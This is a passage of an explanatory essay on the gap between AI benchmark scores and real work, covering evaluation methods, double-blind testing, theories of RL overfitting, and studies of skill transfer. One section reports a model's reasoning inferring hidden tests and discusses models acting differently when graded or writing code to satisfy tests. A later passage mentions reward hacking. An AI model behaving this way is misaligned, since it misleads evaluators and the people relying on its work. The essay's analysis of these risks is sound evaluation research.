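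Reasoning effort and token budget also affect scores. Epoch AI makes a model submit whatever it has once it passes a token limit. The limit is now so high that models rarely reach it unless they are stuck in a loop, but a lower one would make models fail tasks they could complete with more tokens. If a score rises when the tester raises the effort setting or the token limit, the earlier score reflected that setting as well as the model.

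#### Whether single runs understate ability

Most benchmarks report one model's result from one attempt per question. In *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance* (June 2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues argue that this badly understates what is already possible. Most of them work at Martian, which develops software for routing each question to a suitable model.

They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated how well an ideal user could do by choosing among the models and answers:

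| How the user chooses | Attempts per question | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 1 | 82.4% | – | $0.17 |
| Perfect choice of model for each question | 1 | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| Any correct answer from one run of each model | 21 | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Any correct answer from ten runs of each model | 210 | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

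The 82% is therefore a reduction in errors, not a share of performance, and average accuracy rises by 12.8 points. Fowler and colleagues calculate the reduction for each benchmark and then average the results, so going from 97.4% to 100% on an easy coding test counts as a 100% reduction. If they had averaged the error rates first, they would have found a drop from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%.

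They present the 82% as a comparison at matched cost, but in their results the average cost rises about 55-fold. On Terminal-Bench, it rises from $2.61 to $122.89 a task. They expect a user could save much of this by stopping at the first correct answer.

The calculation assumes a free judge that always knows which answer is correct. It also counts lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, and the "any correct answer" score on it is 100% even with one run of each model, but 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time. The 82% is a pass@k result for a whole pool of models, so it is of little use to an employer who can't reliably check answers.

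The 54% figure is more relevant to ordinary use because it involves one attempt and no checking afterward. Fowler and colleagues also corrected it for the tendency to pick whichever model had been lucky in ten runs. It still assumes perfect knowledge of which model suits each question, so it is an upper limit on what routing software could achieve. The finding does suggest that different models fail on different questions, and that a company could gain by using several if it can tell which model suits which kind of question.

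Reporting only the best of many runs, by contrast, makes a score too high. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be roughly 20 points above the true level.

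### When a model recognizes the test

In the `edit_only` case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior," although the issue didn't mention hidden tests. The model had apparently inferred that it was being benchmarked, or had learned to expect tests on any coding task.

One sentence doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result. But if a model can tell a test from a job, a tester can't assume that it behaves the same way in both. It might check its work more carefully when it expects a grader, or write code to satisfy likely tests instead of the person who asked. A difference between test runs and logs of ordinary work on similar tasks would be a sign of this. An employer can make tests harder to recognize by mixing them in with normal requests, using the same files and the same careless wording.

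### Double-blind testing

Secret questions are a good defense against contamination, but testing a company's model normally means sending the questions to the company. The company could promise not to keep them, but the tester would have to trust it. The alternative is for the company to give the tester its model, which few companies would risk.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around this in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The method lets a tester evaluate a model without seeing it and without showing Google the questions or the answers. The test runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which both parties check before Google sends in the model and the tester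 sends in the questions. The program runs only after both have approved the code.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI, tested it with AILuminate safety benchmark prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that a 2024 trial with Anthropic had used only public material, so this pilot was the first time both sides had real secrets to protect.

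The tester still had to trust Google to some extent, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They published no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can work but not whether contamination had been inflating the model's benchmark results.

Double-blind testing stops questions from leaking through the test. It doesn't help if the questions were already public, and it doesn't fix wrong answer keys, unrepresentative tasks or a poor harness. The secrecy could even make those faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, so a secret benchmark needs independent reviewers who can see the questions.

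### What remains of the gap

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a public coding benchmark but completes only 40% of the jobs a company gives it. It scores 70% on newly written tasks of the same kind, or 74% after engineers regrade its answers. Long tasks make up a larger share of the company's work than of the benchmark, and adjusting for this lowers the expected score to 56%. The company then runs the agent with the benchmark's harness and effort setting, and its success rate on real jobs rises to 47%. In this invented example, the corrections shrink the gap from 40 points to 9. If the company tried only 100 jobs, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

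Correcting a benchmark often closes the gap between scores and reliable work by lowering the score, without making the model better at the job. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 is probably a fairer guide to how much of its code is mergeable than a higher score from automatic tests, but scoring the code differently doesn't improve it.

Benchmark faults can't easily explain the failures on real projects either. Contamination could only have raised Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and people judged the work, so narrow automatic tests didn't cause the rejections. A strict human standard or an unsuitable harness may explain some of them, but probably not most. In the rest, the model failed either because its training included too little work of that kind or because it couldn't apply what it had learned from other work.

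## Sutskever's explanation and its rivals

Faults in benchmarks can't explain every job that a high-scoring model fails, so how developers train the models is probably part of the cause. In November 2025, Sutskever tentatively gave Patel two explanations for the gap between test scores and work. RL may make models too single-minded, or developers may be building RL environments that resemble the tests. These explanations call for different remedies.

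### Whether RL makes models single-minded

Sutskever suggested that RL might leave a model so narrowly focused, and so unaware of anything outside its goal, that it can't do basic things. He called this the more whimsical of his two explanations. He thought RL also made models more aware in some ways, and he didn't say how it would cause these failures.

One possible mechanism is that RL rewards only what the grader checks. A model trained extensively to close one bug report at a time might pursue the stated goal and neglect everything else.

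Some failures do look single-minded. In ShellBench's restaurant task, most attempts failed only because the agent didn't name the files the user had asked about. The agent may have pursued the main goal and dropped the rest, or it may have had little practice at citing files. To tell which, a researcher would have to test the same model before and after RL. If RL causes single-mindedness, the model should get worse at some simple tasks it could do before.

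### Environments inspired by evaluations

Sutskever's other explanation starts with the choice of which tasks to build for RL. The possibilities are endless, and developers don't face this choice in pretraining.

A company about to release a model might want it to look good against competitors on the well-known benchmarks in its launch announcement. The team might therefore build RL tasks with the same kinds of instructions, tools and graders as those benchmarks. Training on these tasks would raise the scores, but the model would improve at the other jobs customers have for it only as far as the new skills carry over.

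Sutskever thought that teams did this inadvertently. A benchmark provides a ready-made description of good programming, so a team that sincerely wants a model to program better may copy the benchmark's format. Patel joked that the researchers were the real reward hackers, a term usually applied to AI systems that earn a high score without doing what the scorer wanted.

Sutskever did not think the choice of environments was enough to explain the gap. He said it could do so in combination with inadequate generalization, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model scores 40% on a coding benchmark and also completes 40% of a company's coding jobs. New environments then raise its benchmark score to 80%. If a fraction t of that gain carries over to the company's jobs, the new gap between the benchmark and the jobs is

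gap = (1 − t) × gain on the benchmark

If t is 1, the model also completes 80% of the jobs, so the team's focus on the benchmark creates no gap. If t is 0.25, the model completes only 50% of the jobs and the gap is 30 points. Poor generalization alone wouldn't create such a gap either, because if developers drew their environments at random from all the work that companies need done, each environment would on average improve performance on benchmarks and jobs by the same small amount.

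#### How this differs from contamination

Unlike a contaminated model, a model trained in environments that resemble a benchmark may never have seen the benchmark's questions or answers. It has practiced on thousands of similar tasks and has really improved at that kind of task.

If a tester writes new bug reports in the style of SWE-bench Verified, a contaminated model's score should therefore fall, while a model that has practiced on similar reports should do about as well as before. Secret questions and double-blind testing don't detect this kind of practice. To detect it, a tester has to change the kind of task, for example by asking for a repair that a maintainer would merge instead of one that merely passes the tests.

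### The two programming students

Sutskever illustrated his point with two students who take up competitive programming, in which contestants solve well-defined coding puzzles against the clock. One practices for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel picked the one who had practiced less. Sutskever said models resemble the student with 10,000 hours, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

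The analogy works well as a point about evidence. If two people get the same contest score, the one who needed a hundredth of the practice has probably shown greater general talent. An employer should expect that person to do better at work neither has practiced. Similarly, a benchmark score is weaker evidence of how a model will do on other work if the model was trained heavily on similar tasks.

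The analogy doesn't show that the practice did any harm. The student with 10,000 hours might have had an even worse career without them, so the analogy doesn't support the idea that RL makes models single-minded. Neither Sutskever nor Patel offered data on how contest programmers' careers turn out.

The analogy leaves out the most important part of an explanation, which is what makes the student with 100 hours different. Patel asked what that student had been doing beforehand. Sutskever replied that such students, one of whom he had known as an undergraduate, have an "it" factor, but he did not explain what it was. Patel then suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice, so its apparent breadth would come from the amount of data rather than from good generalization. Sutskever agreed that the quantity of data was a main strength of pretraining,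 but he found it very hard to tell how a model relies on that data, and he saw no human equivalent to pretraining.

Students also have limited time, so practicing for contests leaves them less of it for everything else, whereas a developer can train one model on contests, bookkeeping and contract law if it is willing to pay for all three. An employer whose work consists of contest-style puzzles also has no reason to prefer the student who practiced less.

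### Patel's two responses

Patel saw two ways to deal with the problem. Developers could train models in a wider range of environments, so that they practice building good applications as well as winning contests. Or they could look for a training method that helps models apply what they learn in one environment to others.

Widening the set of training tasks may be affordable. Suppose developers built 100 tasks for each of the roughly 14,000 skills in Europe's ESCO classification, or 1.4 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the range Barber and Denain found to be common, this would cost between $280 million and $2.8 billion, which the largest AI companies could pay. The estimate leaves out the cost of training. It also assumes that someone can write a grader for every skill, which is doubtful for skills like calming an angry customer. And because jobs combine skills and change over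 time, a model that learned only what it had practiced would always need more training tasks.

Sutskever told Patel that his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was pursuing promising ideas about how to understand generalization, but he declined to describe them. He expected value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends, to make RL more efficient, but thought that developers could achieve the same results more slowly without them. He predicted that current methods would make some progress and then "peter out", and that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. After the interview, he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

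Sutskever's later statements add little to his explanation. When Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, he said that the company had research "worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI had then released no notable models or papers. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever was staying silent while one of his investors predicted a first model within days. The newspaper also relayed speculation that the model could update its own weights as it read new material. Such a model would fit the goal Sutskever described to Patel, a system that learns each job after deployment instead of arriving with every skill. But speculation about an unreleased model does not show that SSI has solved the problem.

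The industry's models kept improving, as the steep rise in Remote Labor Index results shows. This doesn't refute Sutskever, who gave no date for the slowdown. Developers may also have made much of the gain by training models in a wider range of environments, as Patel suggested, without finding a better way to generalize.

### Evidence on how companies choose environments

Sutskever's account of what companies do was partly hearsay. He said "from what I hear" when he remarked that every company has teams producing new environments, and he cited Twitter posts for the claim that companies were using more computing power for RL than for pretraining. He had left OpenAI in 2024, before RL with verifiable rewards became a standard stage of training.

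Barber and Denain's interviews are better evidence that companies build and buy environments than of their reasons for doing so. The growth in office tasks, for example, could reflect a company's desire to score well on office benchmarks or to sell to offices. Because customers use the same products for training and benchmarking, an environment could also come to resemble an evaluation without anyone copying one.

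Karpathy was blunter in his review of 2025, writing that teams at AI laboratories inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks, a process he called "benchmaxxing". He reasoned that a benchmark is already almost a training environment because it has tasks and a scoring rule that a program can apply. He gave no examples and, like Sutskever, had left OpenAI, so this is an informed opinion, not a record of what any company did.

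Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, describes starting instead from a single failure that someone has observed in a leading model. One of its engineers then spends about a week on an environment meant to fix it. This is the practice Sutskever described if the failure came from a benchmark, but if it came from a customer's complaint, the work extends the training toward real jobs.

A company could settle the question by publishing a list of its training environments and why it chose each one. Without that list, outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that trains for coding benchmarks from one that trains for customers who pay for coding.

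### Karpathy's account

Karpathy puts less weight on benchmarks and more on whether a program can check the result. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down exact rules for the work, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a model can practice the work. Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, says this requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (the model can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt).

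Fixing a bug meets all three conditions. A program can restore the faulty code in seconds, let the model try thousands of repairs and run the tests on each. Advising a chief executive on which brand to expand meets none of them, because nobody can rerun the following two years to see how the other brands would have done. For work like this, Karpathy writes, developers must train the model to imitate human examples or hope that it generalizes. He concludes that models will improve quickly at checkable tasks, perhaps beyond the best experts, and lag at tasks that need strategy, creativity or common sense.

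Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, also expects a jagged edge, with AI much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. He notes that in scientific discovery, a system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can practice on the single open problem it is meant to solve, so it doesn't need to generalize to others. This helps explain how brilliance and weak generalization could coexist.

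#### Adding what companies care about

Checkability doesn't explain every failure. In the spring of 2026, leading models could rework a 100,000-line program, but some failed a question whose answer a program could check as easily as it checks a sum. The question was whether a user who wants to wash their car should drive or walk to a car wash 50 meters away. These models recommended walking because it was so close.

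Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, uses this example and adds a second condition. Models are good at checkable tasks that "labs care" about, usually because the tasks are worth money. Companies therefore build many coding environments and leave out many other checkable tasks that would earn them little. Labs' choices about what to include also matter in pretraining. Karpathy attributes much of the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data, though many people took it as a sign of general progress.

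This version also explains weaknesses within coding. Karpathy finds models write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he asked one to keep simplifying a small program for training language models, it couldn't. He suspects RL includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. He sees no fundamental obstacle to adding a better one, since he thinks developers can make almost anything checkable to some extent, for example by having several language models judge a piece of writing.

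An earlier experience of Karpathy's suggests that agents' abilities are also uneven within programming. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, quotes him on why coding agents were of little use for nanochat, an unusually structured project of his own. They were very good at routine code that appears all over the internet, but they kept misreading his code because they treated it as conventional. Programming as a whole was checkable and valuable, so on those grounds the agents should have done well. A buyer therefore needs to know how closely a model's training resembles the buyer's own code, as well as whether the model was trained to program.

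The "labs care" explanation can fit almost any result after the fact, because it treats a model's success or failure at a task as evidence of whether its developer cared. Testing it requires a separate measure of effort, such as how many environments a company bought for each kind of work. Like Sutskever's account, it also assumes that models generalize only to a limited extent, since a model that generalized well would not need any practice with car washes.

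### Lee's comparison with robots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee proposed a different limit in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (November 2026). Roboticists use the term sim-to-real gap for the loss in performance when a robot moves from a simulation to the physical world. Lee argues that office work has the same gap.

His examples are walking and hammering. The robotics startup Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, where it could get years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without adjustments. That worked because a floor is easy to simulate. As one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering is harder to simulate because the hammer moves in the hand, so the simulation has to get the forces and friction right. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation.

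Lee illustrates the problem with a 2017 clip in which a simulated hand, trained by trial and error alone, holds a hammer awkwardly. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so the clip shows that RL can find odd techniques, but not that those techniques fail on a real robot.

Lee then extends the comparison to software. The rules of Go are exact, so practice games are the same as real ones. Programming languages also have exact rules, and mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so skills from training should carry over well. Most office jobs involve other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. To train AI for those jobs, companies would have to pay people to demonstrate the work, or deploy a mediocre system and let it learn from its mistakes, and both are slow and expensive. He therefore doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption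 in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Karpathy asks whether an environment can score an attempt, while Lee asks whether a good score there predicts performance outside it. Suppose a model practices negotiating refunds with simulated customers. The environment can reset, run thousands of conversations and score each by the amount paid, so it meets all of Karpathy's conditions. But if the simulated customers always give in after the third polite refusal, the model will learn to refuse three times, and real customers may leave.

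#### Failures without other people

Lee's account doesn't explain many of the failures that researchers have measured. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and ShellBench consists mostly of files in a folder. Both kinds of task are fairly easy to reproduce in a training environment, yet even the best models still fail many of them. Problems with simulating people can't explain why a model makes a house look different from one view to the next.

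Coding also fits the account less neatly than Lee suggests. A training environment can run a program exactly as a customer's computer would, but it can't easily reproduce a maintainer's decision about whether to accept the code. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed automatic tests, which is compatible with a sim-to-real gap within programming.

#### Whether robots still support the comparison

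Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* also gives reason to doubt the robotics half of the argument. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, starting with large-scale imitation and then moving to RL in simulation. He proposes basing the simulations on the real world, training robots in them and then returning the robots to real tasks. If that works, the problem in Lee's hammer example would be temporary.

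Recent benchmark results also suggest faster progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in that year, then improved rapidly. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground, which sells evaluations, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, so Lee's doubts about near-term commercial use may still be right.

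The rankings alone don't show how the language models learned to control robots. If they learned mainly from text, images and code, their skills transferred to a very different kind of task, which would count against Sutskever's view of generalization. If their developers added robot tasks to the training, the gains look more like Karpathy's chess example.

### Telling the accounts apart

All of these accounts predict that models will be good at fixing well-specified bugs and worse at vague work for a demanding client. More unusual evidence is necessary to choose between them:

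| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| RL makes models single-minded | A model gets worse at some simple tasks after RL |
| Developers build environments inspired by evaluations | A model does better on tasks that resemble public benchmarks than on other tasks that are just as checkable and valuable |
| Karpathy: models are good at what is checkable and what companies care about | A model excels at checkable, profitable tasks even if no public benchmark resembles them |
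| Lee: simulations don't match the job | A model does well with simulated customers and badly with real ones, and the difference shrinks as the simulation becomes more accurate |

Karpathy's and Lee's accounts both suggest that models should be good at reconciling freight bills, because the answers are checkable, businesses would pay for the work, and it can all be done in a folder of files. But on ShellBench's version of the task, agents often recommended wrong payments. Karpathy could reply that companies haven't yet put much effort into freight bills, and one task is too little evidence to rule that out. Dozens of such tasks, chosen before anyone saw the results, would be a much better test.

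More than one of the accounts could be true. A company might choose coding environments because customers pay for them, copy their format from a benchmark, and leave out the human reviewer because it can't simulate one. Each choice would matter much less if models could apply what they learned to unfamiliar tasks, or adjust after a few attempts at the real job. The explanations therefore depend on t, the share of a training gain that carries over. Researchers can estimate t by training a model in one environment and testing it in another.

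## Testing whether skills learned by reinforcement learning carry over

Researchers run small-scale tests of Sutskever's claim about weak generalization. They record a model's scores in several environments, train it by RL in one, and then test it again in all of them. The change in the training environment is the held-in gain, and the average change in the other environments is the held-out gain. Dividing the held-out gain by the held-in gain gives an estimate of t. If a model trained in a shopping environment rises from 30% to 80% there and from 40% to 45% in a text game, the estimate is 5/50, or 0.1.

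The estimate is rough because point gains aren't directly comparable between models with different starting scores. A model that starts at 67% can gain at most 33 points, while one that starts at 27% can gain up to 73. A model that starts near zero may be failing only because it writes its answers in a format the grader can't parse, and almost any training that fixes this will look like transfer.

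### Training in one environment at a time

In March 2026, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, reported this experiment for five text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine. TextCraft asks it to craft Minecraft items, ALFWorld to do household chores, and BabyAI to find its way around a grid of rooms. The researchers used two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), and averaged eight attempts at each test task. These are the 7B model's scores:

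| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-in gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
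| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Across the five training runs, the 7B model gained an average of 41.5 points held-in and 3.4 held-out, so t was about 0.08. The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 points held-in and 3.3 held-out, so its t was about 0.07.

Fifteen of the 7B model's 20 held-out scores rose, but over half of the net gain came from BabyAI, where the model was already good. In the other four environments, the held-out gain averaged only 1.7 points. The test sets have between 90 and 400 tasks, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

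Results for particular pairs of training and test environments also varied widely around the average. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than the 14.9 it gained in SearchQA itself. Xi and colleagues found that the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. Both environments need this skill, so practicing it in one helped in the other.

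Training in BabyAI, however, cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at each step, and then chose invalid actions in environments without one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model's WebShop score fell again, from 38.3 to 23.0, when it trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI.

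#### From easy tasks to hard ones

Skills carried over much better within an environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. After the model practiced only the easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Practicing the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4%, so practicing the easy ones produced 94% as much improvement. In the other environments, this figure ranged from 64% in SearchQA to 94% in BabyAI.

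The researchers recommend starting with easy tasks and moving on to hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of ten comparisons with four other ways of using the same tasks, so it is a reasonable default but not always the best choice.

#### One environment after another

The researchers also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. After the second round of training, the model's score in the first environment fell by an average of only 2 points, although its TextCraft score fell by 9 points after training in SearchQA.

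Training in another environment first didn't improve the model's final score in the second environment, which averaged 2.3 points below that of a model trained only there. Xi and colleagues describe sequential training as matching or exceeding single-environment training, but the sequentially trained model scored higher in only five of the 20 pairs.

Training in a second environment added little to performance in the three environments the model had still not seen. The average gain in unseen environments was 3.8 points after training in two environments, compared with 3.4 after one. The order of the training environments could matter more than their number. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA produced a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the reverse order.

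Finally, the researchers mixed tasks from all five environments in a single training run. The model did well in all five, about as well as one trained on them in sequence. The result is encouraging for a developer who can build an environment for every job, but it doesn't measure transfer, because no environment was held out.

### When held-out scores fall

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) got a worse result in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8B Llama model in four environments and repeated each experiment three times. Two of the environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appear in Xi's study. The others were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory.

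The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and a model that scores zero can't get worse. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other also learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and from recordings of its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They call this extra preparation a warm-up and compare it to mid-training, a stage that some developers place between pretraining and RL. These are the success rates, in percent, for the model with the warm-up:

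| Trained by RL in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |

The model gained an average of 36 points in the training environment and lost about 4 elsewhere. All 12 held-out scores fell, so t was negative.

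The two teams' results differ even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by 6 points in Xi's study but lowered it by 8 or 19 points in Liu's, depending on the starting model. The teams used different models, and Liu's had just been trained in WebShop, so part of what Liu and colleagues measured is forgetting. An employer would be equally unhappy with a model that forgets old skills and one that fails to apply them to new work, but more varied training may prevent only the forgetting.

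#### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues proposed that two properties of an environment preserve performance elsewhere. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a successful series of actions. They measured it by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50.

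Sokoban and SciWorld scored well on both properties, and training on them did the least damage to other skills. WebShop shows the agent about 3,060 characters of text at a time, but attempts take only 34 steps on average. ALFWorld attempts average 42 steps, but it shows only about 1,570 characters, roughly half as much as the others. Realism didn't seem to matter much, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household.

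Four environments are too few to establish a rule about two properties, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The environment does affect how much a model loses elsewhere, beyond the effect of how much the model specializes. Specialization alone could have explained why ALFWorld produced the largest held-in gain and the largest losses, and SciWorld the smallest of both. To test this, the researchers trained the model in Sokoban for twice as long. Its held-in gain rose to 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61. The longer training also increased its average held-out loss from 3.7 points to 4.7, but this was still smaller than ALFWorld's 6.7.

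#### Adding irrelevant detail

Planning complexity is hard to change without changing the task, but adding text is easy. In half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues inserted details irrelevant to the goal. An agent told to slice an apple might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. This is meant to make the agent look for the information it needs instead of relying on the exact layout of one environment.

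The added detail improved 11 of the 15 held-out scores, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. One of the largest gains came after training in WebShop, when the warmed-up model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld with the added detail and 17.0% without it. The technique needs few extra resources and generally reduced the drop in held-out scores after RL, but this ALFWorld result was the only one of the 15 in which the model finished above its score before RL.

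#### What the warm-up protected

The warm-up helped the model retain some skills much better. RL in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The warm-up included recordings of WebShop, and the researchers had not removed the failed attempts.

Mid-training did not include Sokoban, and there its effect reversed. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score of the model without mid-training barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%, while the mid-trained model's score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Mid-training therefore seems to help a model keep its performance on the tasks it covers but make losses on other tasks more likely, which is a drawback for a developer who doesn't know what customers will ask for.

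Writing out its reasoning before each action also helped the model in unfamiliar environments. When the researchers turned reasoning off for both training and testing, the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop only 1.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. The other model did slightly better in ALFWorld without reasoning, so a developer who tested only the training environment might have concluded that reasoning wasted tokens. Models trained in WebShop, however, did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

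### Studies in which RL transfers well

Several earlier studies seem to contradict these results. They compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11B Llama model on a card game where it had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the success rate under the new values from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was then tested with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps in the test rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

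The researchers then tested the model on images that differed from those in its training. After training on black cards, RL raised its success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it from 23.6% to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised its success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%.

On the card game, RL still needed a short period of fine-tuning first, because without it the model's output was so rambling that RL failed completely. But after too much fine-tuning on the old rules, RL couldn't restore performance under the new ones.

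Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between subjects. They trained a 14B Qwen3 model on math problems alone, either by RL or by fine-tuning it on correct solutions from a larger model. They then gave it benchmarks in math, in other kinds of reasoning such as science and coding, and in tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions:

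| | Math | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| RL on math | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuning on math | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

By these averages, t for RL was 0.80 for other reasoning and 0.29 for the rest, far above the 0.08 in Xi's study.

One planning benchmark, ACPBench, accounts for two thirds of the improvement in other reasoning. The model's score on it rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with RL and to 68.6% with fine-tuning. The starting model had only been pretrained, so some of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Leaving ACPBench out reduces t to about 0.37, which is still substantial. RL also clearly hurt performance on tasks that need little reasoning much less than fine-tuning did.

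Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed the model's internal representations and word probabilities less than fine-tuning did. This makes sense if RL mostly strengthens behavior the model already shows some of the time, while fine-tuning shifts it toward another model's behavior. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data instead, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap with RL. RL does some filtering automatically, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails.

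#### Which subjects benefit

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one of six domains and tested them on all six. Math, coding and science scores improved even when the model had trained on a different domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved much less unless the model had trained on those tasks.

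The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which covers math, coding and science so heavily that RL in almost any domain can draw out what the model has already learned. They support this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On AIME mathematics problems, their RL-trained 7B model lost its advantage over the model without RL once both had 64 attempts per problem. RL had made it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. On logic puzzles, the RL-trained model stayed ahead, which suggests it had learned something new.

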